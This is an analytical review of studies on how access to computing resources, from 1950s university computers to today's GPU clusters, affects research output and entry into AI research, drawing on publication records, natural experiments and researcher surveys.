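The working paper *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) traces 2,200 computer installations at 184 American universities from the early 1950s to 1971. Computers were so expensive that similar universities often got them years apart. New York University acquired a UNIVAC I, which cost $1.5 million in 1951, in November 1952. The University of Chicago got the same model in May 1958, as a gift from the manufacturer. Until the late 1960s, researchers could rarely use a computer outside their own institution, so a university's installation date largely determined when its staff gained access.

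Some subjects also needed computers more than others. The paper measures this need by the share of a subject's papers from 1940 to 1944 that mentioned calculation by hand or with mechanical devices. It then makes a triple comparison, which takes the gap in gains between calculation-heavy subjects and other subjects at universities with a computer and compares it with the same gap at universities that did not yet have one. Comparing subjects within each university removes the effect of anything that helped the whole university at once, such as a rich donor or an ambitious president.

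Ten years after installation, the more exposed areas of the physical sciences were publishing about 15% more papers than the less exposed ones, and their papers received about 22% more citations. In the social sciences the figures were 10% and 32%. A simpler comparison between universities, subject by subject, gives larger effects. Publications grew by about 31% in subjects that had relied most on calculation and about 17% in those that had relied on it least. The 17% may partly reflect other growth at universities with new computers, which is a reason to trust the triple comparison more.

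Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that computers helped most where scientists already knew what they wanted to calculate but couldn't do it. Weather forecasting is their clearest example. Lewis Fry Richardson described the method in 1922, but no one could make it work in practice until digital computers arrived. Similarly, the main ideas behind neural networks became practical only decades later, when machines were fast enough. However, the results cover papers and citations, so they don't show whether a physics department that publishes 15% more has hired more people or has the same people working faster.

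### More time on a shared supercomputer

Most researchers today can get some compute, so the practical question is how much. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, studied this using records from XSEDE, a programme through which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave academics free time on a network of supercomputers. A committee first judged how much time each project needed. Because demand always exceeded supply, the programme cut every award by a formula that depended on how much time was available that quarter. Two projects with the same assessed need could therefore receive different amounts.

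Across 711 projects, 10% more computing time led to 15% more papers. This effect is surprisingly large, because with constant returns to scale, 10% more compute and the same number of people should give less than 10% more output. One reason may be that some simulations produce nothing publishable until they reach a minimum size, so a small cut in computing time can prevent a whole paper. Researchers with more computing time also chose newer and less popular topics, and their work received fewer citations, although journal quality did not change.

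If the result held in AI, a compute grant that met 90% of a project's needs instead of 80% would be worth considerably more than you would expect from the extra GPU-hours alone. But the study can't show how compute affects entry, because it covered only projects by academics who had already applied for and won supercomputer time.

### Universities that bought supercomputers

Studies of university supercomputer purchases are the most relevant to the effects of a campus GPU cluster. They also have the weakest designs, because universities choose whether to buy a supercomputer, whereas XSEDE's formula was outside researchers' control.

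*Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities* (Apon, Ngo, the economist Paul Wilson and others, 2014) compared universities that had a supercomputer with those that didn't. It measured technical efficiency, which is how much a department produces compared with the best departments that have similar resources. The data came from a National Research Council survey of 212 institutions, 177 of them research universities, according to Lab Manager's *Supercomputers Give Universities a Competitive Edge, Researchers Find*. Departments of chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history were more efficient at universities with a supercomputer. There was no such advantage in computer science, economics or English, and the results for biology were mixed.

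Historians in the 2000s had little use for supercomputers, so supercomputers are unlikely to explain the apparent gain in history departments' efficiency. More likely, universities with supercomputers were also better in other ways, such as their libraries, administration or students. If so, part of the apparent gain in chemistry and physics must also come from these advantages, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

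In an earlier study, *High Performance Computing Instrumentation and Research Productivity in U.S. Universities*, Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2010) tried to follow 193 universities over time, comparing each with its own past average. They used the Top 500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest computers, as a record of which universities had invested in high-performance computing. The table shows the estimated effects of a one-point rise in a university's score on the list.

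| Outcome | Same year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF funding | +$2.4 million | −$1.3 million (not significant) | −$3.1 million |
| Publications | +60 | +13 (not significant) | −63 |

The paper concludes that the benefits of a supercomputer fade within about two years and that universities have to keep investing to preserve them, but its own numbers don't support that advice. If a university raised its score by one point and held it there, all three effects would apply at once by the third year, leaving it with about $2 million less NSF funding a year than before and only about 10 more publications.

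Timing is a better explanation for at least some of this pattern. Apon and colleagues point out that NSF grants often run for several years but are counted in the data when they are awarded. A university that wins a large grant in the year its machine appears on the list will therefore seem to lose funding afterwards, even while it is still spending the money. A new supercomputer is also unlikely to raise publications in the same year, because research and peer review take so long. The machine and the extra papers probably both came from a research programme that was already growing.

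Smith, Gemmill and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions*, fitted a research production function to 86 yearly observations from five large American research universities. The inputs were the capacity of each university's central computing service, measured in teraflops (trillions of calculations a second), and the pay of the staff who ran it. An extra 100 teraflops was associated with about 20 more publications a year, and an extra $100,000 in staff pay with about 137 more.

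This is the only one of the university studies that counts doctorates, so it comes closest to measuring entry. An extra $100,000 of staff pay was associated with about eight more doctorates a year, while an extra 100 teraflops of computing capacity was associated with about one more, which was not statistically significant. Capacity had a clear positive association with doctorates at two of the five universities and no such association at the other three.

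$100,000 pays for roughly one member of support staff, who cannot be responsible for eight doctorates and 137 publications every year, so the staffing result doesn't show that universities should hire support staff instead of buying machines. Growing universities hire more computing staff, buy more machines and graduate more students at about the same time, and the model can't separate the effect of staffing from the effect of growth. The staffing result may still be partly true, since a newcomer who can't get their software to run gains little from a bigger cluster.

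In a more recent study, *Powering Innovation*, Wang, Huynh and Tang (2026) used difference-in-differences and found that universities with access to a high-performance computing platform became significantly more efficient at producing research. They attribute this partly to the platforms' role in attracting and training leading researchers. The benefit varied with a university's region, rank and type, and did not rise in proportion to its research output or its number of elite researchers.

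Attracting leading scientists to a platform moves them from other universities without increasing the total number of researchers in the field, and a difference-in-differences study may count each move twice. Training does increase the total, but slowly, and a university may train more students because it has recruited more supervisors. To show that the field has grown, a study would have to separate new researchers from those who moved from elsewhere.

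### A budget that doubled and then stopped growing

Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. The increase affected the whole field at once, so movement between universities cannot explain the result. After that the budget grew more slowly than the cost of research, and by 2008 it bought roughly a tenth less than in 2003. There is no untreated group to compare with, but the changes were large and the agency kept good records.

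As the NIH's budget grew, applications for its research project grants rose from about 24,000 in 1998 to about 35,000 in 2003. The agency also made more awards, so the success rate stayed at around 30%. After the budget levelled off, applications kept rising, to about 46,000 in 2006, while the number of awards fell. Only 20% of applications succeeded that year, even though the agency had about twice as much money as in 1998.

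The drop in awards follows from the way multi-year grants work. If a funder supports 4,000 four-year grants at a time, then in a normal year 1,000 grants end and 1,000 new ones can start. If the budget doubles over five years at a steady rate, the funder can also spend each year's increase on new grants, and by the fifth year it starts about 2,600. If the budget then stays flat, new grants can start only when old ones end, so the next year the number of new grants drops by more than a third, to about 1,700.

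Newcomers suffer most from such a drop because they have no existing grant to support them. The number of new American doctorates in the biological sciences hardly changed during the doubling, then grew by about a third between 2003 and 2008, after the doubling had ended. This delay was to be expected because training takes years, and many of these graduates had started their studies when money was plentiful. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Richard Freeman, who developed the cobweb model of engineers' pay, and John Van Reenen argued that the slowdown had created a career crisis for young researchers, and that research budgets should rise gradually.

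The average age at which PhDs won their first major NIH grant rose from about 36 in 1980 to about 42 in the mid-2000s, and much of that increase came before the doubling began in 1998. The doubling did not reverse the trend. Established laboratories were well placed to win the new money, and they used some of it to employ more graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, who later needed grants of their own.

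The doubling gives the strongest evidence in this section that more resources can produce more researchers. But most of the money went to people, including students' stipends, which a compute grant does not cover. The doubling also shows the danger of building up a programme quickly and then holding it steady. That danger may be greater in AI because hardware prices change so fast. Because H100 rents rose 35% during 2026, a compute programme with a fixed dollar budget would have bought about 26% fewer H100-hours at the end of the year than at the beginning.

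### From old supercomputers to GPUs

The finding that supercomputers did nothing for computer science is out of date, so it is weak evidence against campus GPU clusters. The National Research Council collected its data in the mid-2000s, several years before AlexNet, when most computer scientists worked on theory, software or systems that ran on ordinary machines and relatively few worked on neural networks. The history of the first university computers suggests that the gains go to subjects in which a lack of computing holds people back. That description fits training and studying neural networks today far better than it fit computer science in 2005, though it may fit mathematical work on AI no better.

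The supercomputers in the older studies were also a different kind of machine from those used for AI. The Top 500 ranks computers by how fast they solve large systems of equations at high numerical precision, which suits physics and engineering. Neural networks can train at much lower precision, and a student who wants to run many small experiments may care more about queue length than peak speed. A university's place on the list is therefore a poor guide to how much useful compute its AI researchers have.

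Cheap access to computing power might help outsiders in AI research less than the Kinect and BITNET studies suggest, except in topics where small models are enough. One Kinect was enough to do publishable work, and a laboratory gained little from having a hundred, whereas a hundred GPUs are a large advantage over one in much of AI research.

Giving more compute to a few researchers also differs from giving it to everyone. In the XSEDE study, researchers who received more computing time could publish more without affecting the chances of most others in their field. If every AI researcher received 10% more compute, competition for jobs and conference places could cancel much of the benefit, and the effect on the whole field could be much smaller than the effect of giving more compute to a single project.

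The hardest problem is still that universities that get more computing power differ from those that don't, and the current wave of purchases will not solve it. In June 2026 Texas A&M (2026) announced that its machine VISION was the most powerful supercomputer at any American university and 66th in the world, and presented it as a way to lead in AI research. Other universities are buying GPU clusters too, partly to recruit staff. In a few years, researchers will be able to compare the number of new AI researchers at these universities with the number elsewhere. But a university that can afford such a machine can usually also afford more professors and more doctoral places, either of which would bring in new researchers even without the machine.

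## What the publication record shows about who takes part in AI research

Every research paper lists its authors, and most list the authors' employers, so publication records show who takes part in AI research more directly than studies of other sciences can. In computer science, the relevant papers are mostly conference papers. *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science* (2018) traced 517,763 people who had published in both conferences and journals by 2016. Of these, 64% had started with a conference paper and 25% with a journal article. But few papers fully describe the compute behind them, so researchers who want to link compute to participation have to infer the compute from a university's rank, the words in abstracts, or the papers that do describe their hardware.

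### Firms and elite universities after 2012

For *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, such as NeurIPS, and the other 47 covered subjects such as algorithms and mobile computing. Ahmed and Wahed treated AlexNet's victory in 2012 as a shock, because few people had expected neural networks trained on GPUs to do so well and universities and companies could not have prepared for it.

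Ahmed and Wahed wanted to estimate how many papers each group of institutions would have published at AI conferences without the shock. Difference-in-differences requires AI and non-AI conferences to have followed parallel paths before 2012, which they couldn't confirm. They instead used a related method called generalised synthetic control, which builds an artificial comparison for each AI conference out of the 47 non-AI conferences. For example, if a group's papers at an AI conference had moved in step with a certain mixture of database and graphics conferences until 2012, the same mixture would be used to predict the group's papers at that AI conference afterwards. The estimated effect is the actual number of papers minus the prediction.

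The table shows the average effect per AI conference per year from 2012 to 2019, with universities grouped by QS World University Ranking.

| Group | Average papers per conference per year, all 57 conferences | Change at AI conferences, full count | Change at AI conferences, split count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | 23 | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 67 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
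| Ranked 51–100 | 35 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Ranked 101–200 | 32 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Ranked 201–300 | 20 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Ranked 301–500 | 22 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

One passage in the paper gives the loss for ranks 201–300 as 8 papers, but the introduction and results table both give 14.

In the full count, a paper by one author at Google and one at a top-50 university counts once for each group. The split count divides the credit for each paper among its authors and their employers. The gains of large firms and top universities are about half as large in the split count, because many of their extra papers were joint work. Firms published about 41 more papers per conference per year with universities, 26 of them with a top-50 university, and only 8 more on their own. Universities ranked 51–200 also lost ground in the split count.

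Historically Black colleges and universities in the United States showed no clear change, but they published few papers to begin with. Together they had 260 papers at the AI conferences in twenty years, while Microsoft had 3,302.

Ahmed and Wahed tested these results. Software engineering conferences, which deep learning had hardly affected, showed no jump in papers from large technology firms after 2012. AI conferences also showed no jump when the researchers set the date of the shock to 2009 instead. Grouping universities by their 2011 rank, which the shock could not have affected, barely changed the results for ranks 201–500. With the US News ranking, however, the gain for the top 50 was 19 papers instead of 40, and the loss for ranks 301–500 was no longer significant. The loss for ranks 201–300 was about 14 or 15 papers in all three versions, so it is one of the more reliable findings.

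### What else changed after 2012

These tests make it likely that AI conferences changed after 2012 in a way that the rest of computer science did not, but they can't show that compute was the cause. AlexNet ran on two gaming cards, which any university in the ranking could have bought. Its success also made large datasets more valuable, raised the pay of people who understood neural networks, and led firms to hire professors and buy start-ups for their staff. Ahmed and Wahed's estimate combines the effects of these changes with any effect of compute. They describe most of the changes themselves and name skilled people and data as important inputs alongside compute.

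The timing fits the compute explanation fairly well. The effect for large technology firms was small until about 2014, grew faster from 2016 and reached around 180 papers per conference in 2019, while leading models were using more hardware. But salaries and investment in AI were also rising in those years.

Ahmed and Wahed tried to isolate the effect of compute by using OpenAI's estimates of the computation used for the best-known models of each year. When this figure rose, firms published many more papers, top-50 universities published a few more, and universities ranked below 100 published somewhat fewer. However, the figure is the same for every institution in a given year and rose most steeply at the end of the period, so anything else that grew rapidly in the late 2010s would have produced a similar result. The study has no data on how much compute each university had.

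Ahmed and Wahed's analysis of abstracts from one large AI conference gives more direct evidence about access to computing power. Abstracts from firms and top universities mentioned GPUs more often, while those from universities ranked 301–500 more often mentioned computational cost and older methods such as support vector machines, which run well on ordinary computers. A shortage of GPUs would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of staff who knew how to train neural networks. Ahmed and Wahed point out that much of this knowledge was unwritten at the time and passed from person to person.

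The size of the losses is also hard to explain by a shortage of compute alone. The 100 universities ranked 201–300 lost an average of about 0.14 papers each per conference per year, while the 200 ranked 301–500 lost about 0.03. The lower-ranked group had about half as many papers per university to lose, which explains only part of this difference. If lack of hardware were the main cause, that group should have lost at least as large a proportion of its papers as the higher-ranked one. Ahmed and Wahed write that the divergence grows with the gap in rank, but their figures for ranks 201–500 don't fit that pattern.

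### Fewer papers than predicted, but perhaps more than before

The estimates compare universities' publications with a prediction that accounts for the size of each conference, so universities ranked 201–300 did not necessarily publish less AI research after 2012 than before it.

In the model, every 100 papers added to a conference include 12.6 from universities ranked 201–300. If an AI conference grew by 500 papers, these universities would be expected to publish 63 more papers there, or about 49 more after subtracting the 14 lost to the shock. The same calculation for universities ranked 301–500 gives about 72 more. The largest AI conferences grew by more than 500 papers between 2012 and 2019, so many of the universities that Ahmed and Wahed describe as crowded out were probably publishing more AI papers at the end of the period than at the beginning, even though they had a smaller share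 of a much larger total.

A group's share of papers at leading conferences can fall while the number of researchers grows. The share still matters to newcomers, because employers judge candidates partly by whether they have published at those conferences.

The number of papers is also a poor guide to the number of people. In the full count, a paper by eight new doctoral students at one university counts the same as a paper by one professor. When a professor moves to a technology firm, papers shift from one group to another, but the size of the field does not change. The study also covers only the most selective conferences, so someone who enters the field through a workshop, a smaller conference or a journal does not appear in it.

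### First-time authors

To measure entry, researchers would have to count people publishing their first AI paper. The best records come from natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, because most of its papers are in one archive, the ACL Anthology.

*The State of NLP Literature* (2019) used this archive to measure authors' academic age, the number of years since their first paper there. The median was 3 years for most of 2007 to 2015, then fell to 2. The average, which had risen for decades, began to fall around 2016. These declines suggest that many newcomers were arriving at about the time when Ahmed and Wahed found firms and elite universities pulling ahead fastest. Some of these newcomers were probably established machine learning researchers who had only recently begun to work on language.

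It has become harder since then to tell new people from new venues. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) links papers from 23 conferences and journals to 320,775 authors. Output at the main NLP conferences and their associated venues rose from about 975 papers in 2015 to more than 8,700 in 2025. Among new authors with at least three first-author papers on language, the share who published mostly at these venues fell from 84% for those who started in 2019 to 74% for those who started in 2024, while the share who published mostly at general machine learning conferences rose from 5% to 21%. A count of first-time authors at NLP conferences alone would therefore miss more newcomers each year.

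Jurgens's data also give a rough figure for retention. Of 5,403 authors who had established themselves in NLP between 2015 and 2020, 4,181 published at least one more paper on language between 2021 and 2026. The other 23% may have left research, changed subject or joined companies that publish little. The records don't show whether access to compute was a factor.

No one appears to have published counts of first-time AI authors by university rank, or by country across the whole field. This is the most important gap in the publication evidence, and existing data could fill it. Jurgens has already matched authors across venues, and OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, records authors' affiliations. Researchers could count how many people published their first AI paper from a university ranked 201–300 in 2010, 2015 and 2025, and how many were still publishing three years later. If the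 number of newcomers at these universities had stopped growing while the rest of the field expanded, the case that compute keeps people out would be much stronger.

The closest available evidence comes from one area that has long been short of resources. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) counted 78 authors of work on African languages in 2006 and 1,103 in 2024, a rise of about 16% a year. The number of papers grew at almost the same rate, from 21 to 287, so longer author lists cannot explain the increase. These figures include experienced researchers and people living outside Africa. But they show that a research area with little money could grow fourteenfold while leading models became much more expensive to train.

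### Universities and the largest models

Universities have withdrawn most clearly from training the largest models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) used a dataset of about 650 notable models and selected those in the top quarter for compute among models of their time. Academic laboratories produced around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and around 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, industry-only teams produced about 81%.

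The gap was even wider among the largest language and image models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies produced 16 on their own and universities produced one on their own. The largest such model from a university-led team used supercomputers at a US national laboratory, but it used less than 1% of the compute of the largest industry model.

Money was one reason for this, and Besiroglu and colleagues also point to engineering. Few university groups employ the specialists needed to split a model across many machines and repair a training run when hardware fails, and free GPU-hours don't provide those specialists.

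Universities also became less prominent in whole topics that use a lot of compute. The same study examined about 1.2 million publications in 25 areas of machine learning from 2012 to 2021 and counted how often their abstracts used words related to large-scale computing. A 10% rise in such words was associated with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers written by academics alone. In natural language processing, the fall was 2.4%.

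This correlation is weaker evidence than the figures on large models. The researchers took the words from abstracts about models that used a lot of compute, most of which probably came from industry. The list includes names of industry models such as GPT and Megatron, as well as general words such as "size" and "days", so some of the correlation may come from the way companies write. The researchers report that other reasonable word lists gave similar results. A topic's academic-only share also falls when a doctoral student writes a paper with a company co-author, even though the student is still at university.

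### The move to open-weight models

Academics who could no longer train the largest models turned to studying and adapting models that companies had released. An early example was BERT, a language model whose parameters Google published in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and closely related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers.

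In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at papers from eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. Papers about foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks, grew from 2% of accepted papers in 2022 to 35% in 2024. These papers most often used models from Meta's open-weight LLaMA family.

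Most of this research came from universities. Hao and colleagues classified each paper by its senior author's employer and counted 4,851 academic papers and 1,425 from industry. These counts include several hundred papers that one conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. The academic papers came from 611 institutions and the industry papers from 163, although Google and Microsoft each published more than any single university. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) also found that academic institutions had become more prominent alongside industry in research on large language models.

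The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, the same number as in the month-long project priced at the start of this report. The mean was 46, because a few projects used thousands. Only 13% of the papers were mainly about training a model from scratch, the only kind of work that needed significantly more GPUs. About 49% studied models in use, and 36% adapted or analysed models that had already been through their main training.

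The median of four GPUs is uncertain because most papers don't give a number, and those that do often give one that is too low. Hao and colleagues used a language model to read the papers, and it found a number of GPUs in only 16.5% of them. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. In this sample, the language model found GPU numbers in 116 papers, while two human readers found them in 172. If the model missed the same share elsewhere, about a quarter of all papers gave the number. For 140 papers, the researchers could compare the published number with the author's survey answer. In 46% of these cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15% fewer. Some authors explained that they had run experiments that were left out of the final version.

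Other omissions bias the median in the opposite direction. A team that sends questions to a company's model over the internet may need no GPUs of its own and so have none to report. Counting such papers as zero would lower the median.

It is unclear whether having more GPUs helps a paper get accepted. Hao and colleagues write that greater access to GPUs was associated with higher acceptance rates at the eight conferences, but only one of these, the International Conference on Learning Representations, publishes its rejected papers. Its rejected papers had used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar. Some organisers try to keep hardware from deciding which papers are accepted. For example, the Conference on Language Modeling asks reviewers to bear in mind that most researchers do not have access to large-scale compute.

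### Compute and citations

A newcomer with few GPUs might publish a paper but have little influence. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, tested how closely hardware and influence are related in 13,921 papers from three NLP conferences held between 2020 and 2025. For the 5,360 papers that reported both the type and number of GPUs, they measured computing capacity by multiplying the number of GPUs by the chip's theoretical top speed.

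Computing capacity was far more concentrated than citations. From 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most capacity had 84 to 90% of the total capacity but only 27 to 32% of the citations. Chen and colleagues also compared papers on the same topic from the same year, adjusting for conference and team size. Papers with ten times as much capacity ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations on average, for example at the 53.5th percentile instead of the 50th. Adding capacity to the statistical model explained only 0.4% more of the variation between papers.

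The advantage of compute still isn't negligible, since the expected number of citations was 61% higher with the same tenfold increase. Both results can be true because a few papers receive an enormous number of citations, which affects the average much more than the ranking. Of the papers in the top fifth for capacity, 14.5% were among the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of other papers.

The sample's main weakness as evidence about entry is that everyone in it had already published at a leading conference. Compute could determine who manages to publish at all and still explain little about citations among those who do, just as height matters a great deal for who becomes a professional basketball player but is a poor guide to which professionals score the most points. Comparing papers within a topic also hides any effect of compute on the choice of topic. A student who moves from training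 language models to studying grammar because they lack GPUs is compared only with other people who study grammar.

The same data suggest that the capacity of the hardware behind a typical paper is growing quickly. The median rose nearly fourteenfold, from about 91 trillion calculations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is the top speed of four A100s, a data-centre GPU from 2020. MIT FutureTech estimates that the cost of a training run falls 114-fold between 2012 and 2026, which implies a fall of only about fivefold over five years. If both figures are roughly right, and projects ran for as long as before, authors were spending more on compute per paper even as each calculation became cheaper. One would expect this if researchers were competing for places.

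The increase in top speed may partly reflect changes in reporting. Only about 15% of papers gave full details of their GPUs in 2020, compared with 49% in 2025, and the two groups of papers may differ in other ways. Top speed also doesn't measure how long the GPUs ran. Most of the increase came from newer chips. Only 12% of papers with a known number of GPUs used nine or more in 2025, so the typical project still fitted on a single machine.

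### How entry can stay open while leading-edge training closes

Universities have pulled back from training the largest models but can still publish many papers, because very few research projects involve training such a model. In 2022, 23 new models with more than a billion parameters appeared, while the eight conferences that Hao and colleagues studied accepted 34,828 papers in three years. Companies could therefore take over all large-scale training without pushing many people out of the field.

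Open-weight models also reduce the compute a newcomer needs. The cost of a student's project on a released model depends on the model's size and the number of experiments, not on what the model cost to train. When a company spends ten times as much on its next model and releases a version that still fits on one GPU, the student can study a better model for the same money. In the entry condition V > T + pm, the number of GPU-hours m falls for people who build on released models but keeps rising for anyone who wants to train a leading one.

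This route into research depends on companies continuing to publish their models. Publishing helps them attract staff and lets outsiders find faults for free, but companies also have reasons to keep their best work secret. They already share less than universities. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, 81% of all-academic teams had published their code, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the rate for all-industry teams was about 32 percentage points lower. The sample is small, but the difference matters to newcomers, who often start by running and changing someone else's code.

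Some questions can't be answered with a finished model. For example, finding out how a large model would have turned out with different training data requires training it again. Researchers who enter through open-weight models also get little practice running large training jobs, which may count against them when they apply to the companies that do most of this work. They can become AI researchers without ever being able to work on the largest models.

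The data on the hardware used for papers end in 2025, before GPU prices rose sharply. Projects that people dropped or never started in 2026 because they lacked GPUs would be missing mainly from the 2027 conferences.

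## What researchers say limits them

Publication records show which projects researchers finished, but surveys can also find out which ones they gave up and why. Most respondents to such surveys had at some point lacked enough compute. But when respondents to one survey had to choose between compute and other resources, more of them chose people than compute.

### The 2022 survey of American AI researchers

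*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these surveys, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran in mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. CSET collected email addresses for 27,172 people with American affiliations who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Many company researchers publish little, so CSET added 3,894 addresses of people whose LinkedIn profiles listed an AI engineering job or a technical post at an AI start-up.

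In the end 410 people completed the survey and another 123 answered part of it. That is fewer than 2% of the addresses, so the results could be far off if people with strong views on compute were more likely to reply. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, which holds the survey's questions and code, mentions 47 further responses gathered through personal networks. Including them did not change the main results, but so few responses were unlikely to change them.

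Gelles and colleagues asked respondents about the project they thought had contributed most to their field. For this project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. The survey also asked what respondents would do first if their current budget doubled. About 52% would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

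The 90% figure is not very informative, because almost no research succeeds without skill. The budget question is more useful because it made researchers choose. But a researcher who would spend extra money on hiring lacks money, not necessarily people to hire. The answer is equally consistent with a field that has many qualified applicants but few paid posts and with one that has too few applicants.

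Respondents also reported that in the past two years they had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Over the same period, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, while 43% had never rejected one for that reason. Researchers who lack compute apparently shrink their projects more often than they end them, and those who do so remain in the field.

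### Typical users and heavy users

Academics in the survey had spent much less money than company researchers on their most compute-intensive project, but the two groups' GPU-hours did not differ significantly. One reason for the mismatch is that 82% of the academics used machines on their own premises, compared with 52% of the company researchers, and people may report no cost for using a cluster their university has already paid for. The academics may also have had slower chips, a difference that GPU-hours don't measure.

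*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier survey, from July 2021, of 312 people in natural language processing. Of the 229 who gave a number of GPUs, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each, and together they had 86% of all the GPUs in the survey. Large companies had the highest share of these extreme cases, but most company researchers were not among them. This helps explain why a comparison of typical researchers can find little difference between universities and companies, even if a few company teams have most of the chips.

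Gelles and colleagues found a clearer divide between heavy and light users of compute. The more GPU-hours people had used on their largest project, the more they worried that a lack of compute would keep them from contributing to AI over the next decade. Academics among the heaviest users worried most. Heavy users also changed their plans more often because they didn't have enough compute.

The researchers with the most compute complained most about not having enough. Gelles and colleagues suggest that this is because some researchers choose topics and methods that need a lot of compute, and these choices then affect how much they worry about it. Someone who studies how models behave as they grow has to keep training larger ones, whereas someone who works on a small robot may be little affected if GPU prices double. Academics who use the most compute probably also compete most directly with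 companies.

In a fuller report on the same survey, CSET found that most academics did not name compute as a major factor that could make them leave for a company, although heavy users of compute were more likely to. This result doesn't cover academics who had already left for a larger cluster, because CSET either surveyed them as company researchers or did not survey them.

### Four GPUs for a few days

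*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of the hardware available to 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in several countries. About 60% of them were doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, while those with more access could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest generation. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four gaming cards in a desktop computer.

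About 85% of respondents had no budget for renting GPUs in the cloud, so the rise in rental prices in 2026 would have had little direct effect on most of them. Buying was cheaper for anyone who would keep the machine busy. A server with eight A100s cost under $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Most of these researchers depend on what their university has already bought and on how long the queue for it is. One respondent described waiting two or three days for a GPU, and another said that waits were much longer before conference deadlines.

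Two-thirds of respondents rated their access at 3 or lower on a scale of 1 to 5. A 3 meant that they could run "many but not all" of the experiments they wanted, so these ratings don't necessarily show widespread dissatisfaction. The sample was small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited it through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so people unhappy with their GPUs may have been more likely to respond.

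Khandelwal and colleagues then tested what such hardware can do. One test was to train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, which its developers had trained in three days on 64 GPUs. Four A100s would need 41 days with ordinary settings, or 18 with a well-chosen combination of methods for saving time and memory. Four H100s would need eight days, and renting them for that long would cost about $2,300 at late-2026 prices. Two older gaming cards would need more than 100 days.

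In this example, knowing which settings to use helped more than doubling the number of GPUs. Surveys that list compute and talent as separate answers make them look more distinct than they are. A respondent who says they lack compute may partly lack an engineer, and one who says they lack skilled people may want someone who can get more out of the GPUs they have.

### Why the surveys seem to disagree

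In Lee and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents had been unable in the past year to run experiments important to one of their projects because they lacked compute. This result and the CSET survey's can both be right, because Lee and colleagues asked only whether compute had been a problem, whereas Gelles and colleagues also asked respondents to weigh it against other problems. Someone who could not run an important experiment last year may still want another colleague more than additional compute.

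The samples differed too. About 38% of Lee and colleagues' respondents were students, who reported the fewest GPUs and the most trouble reproducing earlier results. Students are also the group closest to entering the field. If newcomers learn to do research by reproducing known results, a shortage that stops a professor from running one experiment may deprive a student of part of their training. Lee and colleagues received no responses from Africa, so they missed some of the researchers likely to have the least compute.

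Researchers at small companies reported some of the lowest GPU counts but the least trouble running experiments. They had presumably chosen work their machines could handle. The number of GPUs researchers have is therefore a poor guide to whether they feel they have enough.

### After language models spread

The CSET survey is out of date because AI research has changed so much since 2022. Its lead author, Micah Musser, argued in *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT* (The Hill, 2023) that language models gave a misleading picture of the field's needs. He pointed out that about 75% of the latest 25 notable models in a widely used database were language models, but that far fewer than three-quarters of AI researchers worked on them. This was a fair point at the time, but papers on foundation models multiplied over the next two years, and the work Musser could treat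 as unusual is now common.

Chen and colleagues found the highest computing capacity in papers on language modelling, code-writing models, and agents built on language models. If many researchers have moved into these topics, more of them may now be heavy users, the group that worried most in 2022. But people who adapt an open-weight model may need only the four GPUs they already have. A new survey could show which effect is larger.

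No one seems to have repeated the CSET questions. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, a 2026 article for the Computing Community Consortium, Allen and Taufer still take their figures for academics' GPUs from the 50 people who answered a survey in April 2024, and they call for new surveys and interviews. The survey that Hao and colleagues sent to people who had published foundation model papers measured how many GPUs they had used, not what had held them back. According to the TechSpot article *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, 76% of the 475 AI researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that adding compute and data to current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, but researchers who think this may still lack the compute for their own experiments.

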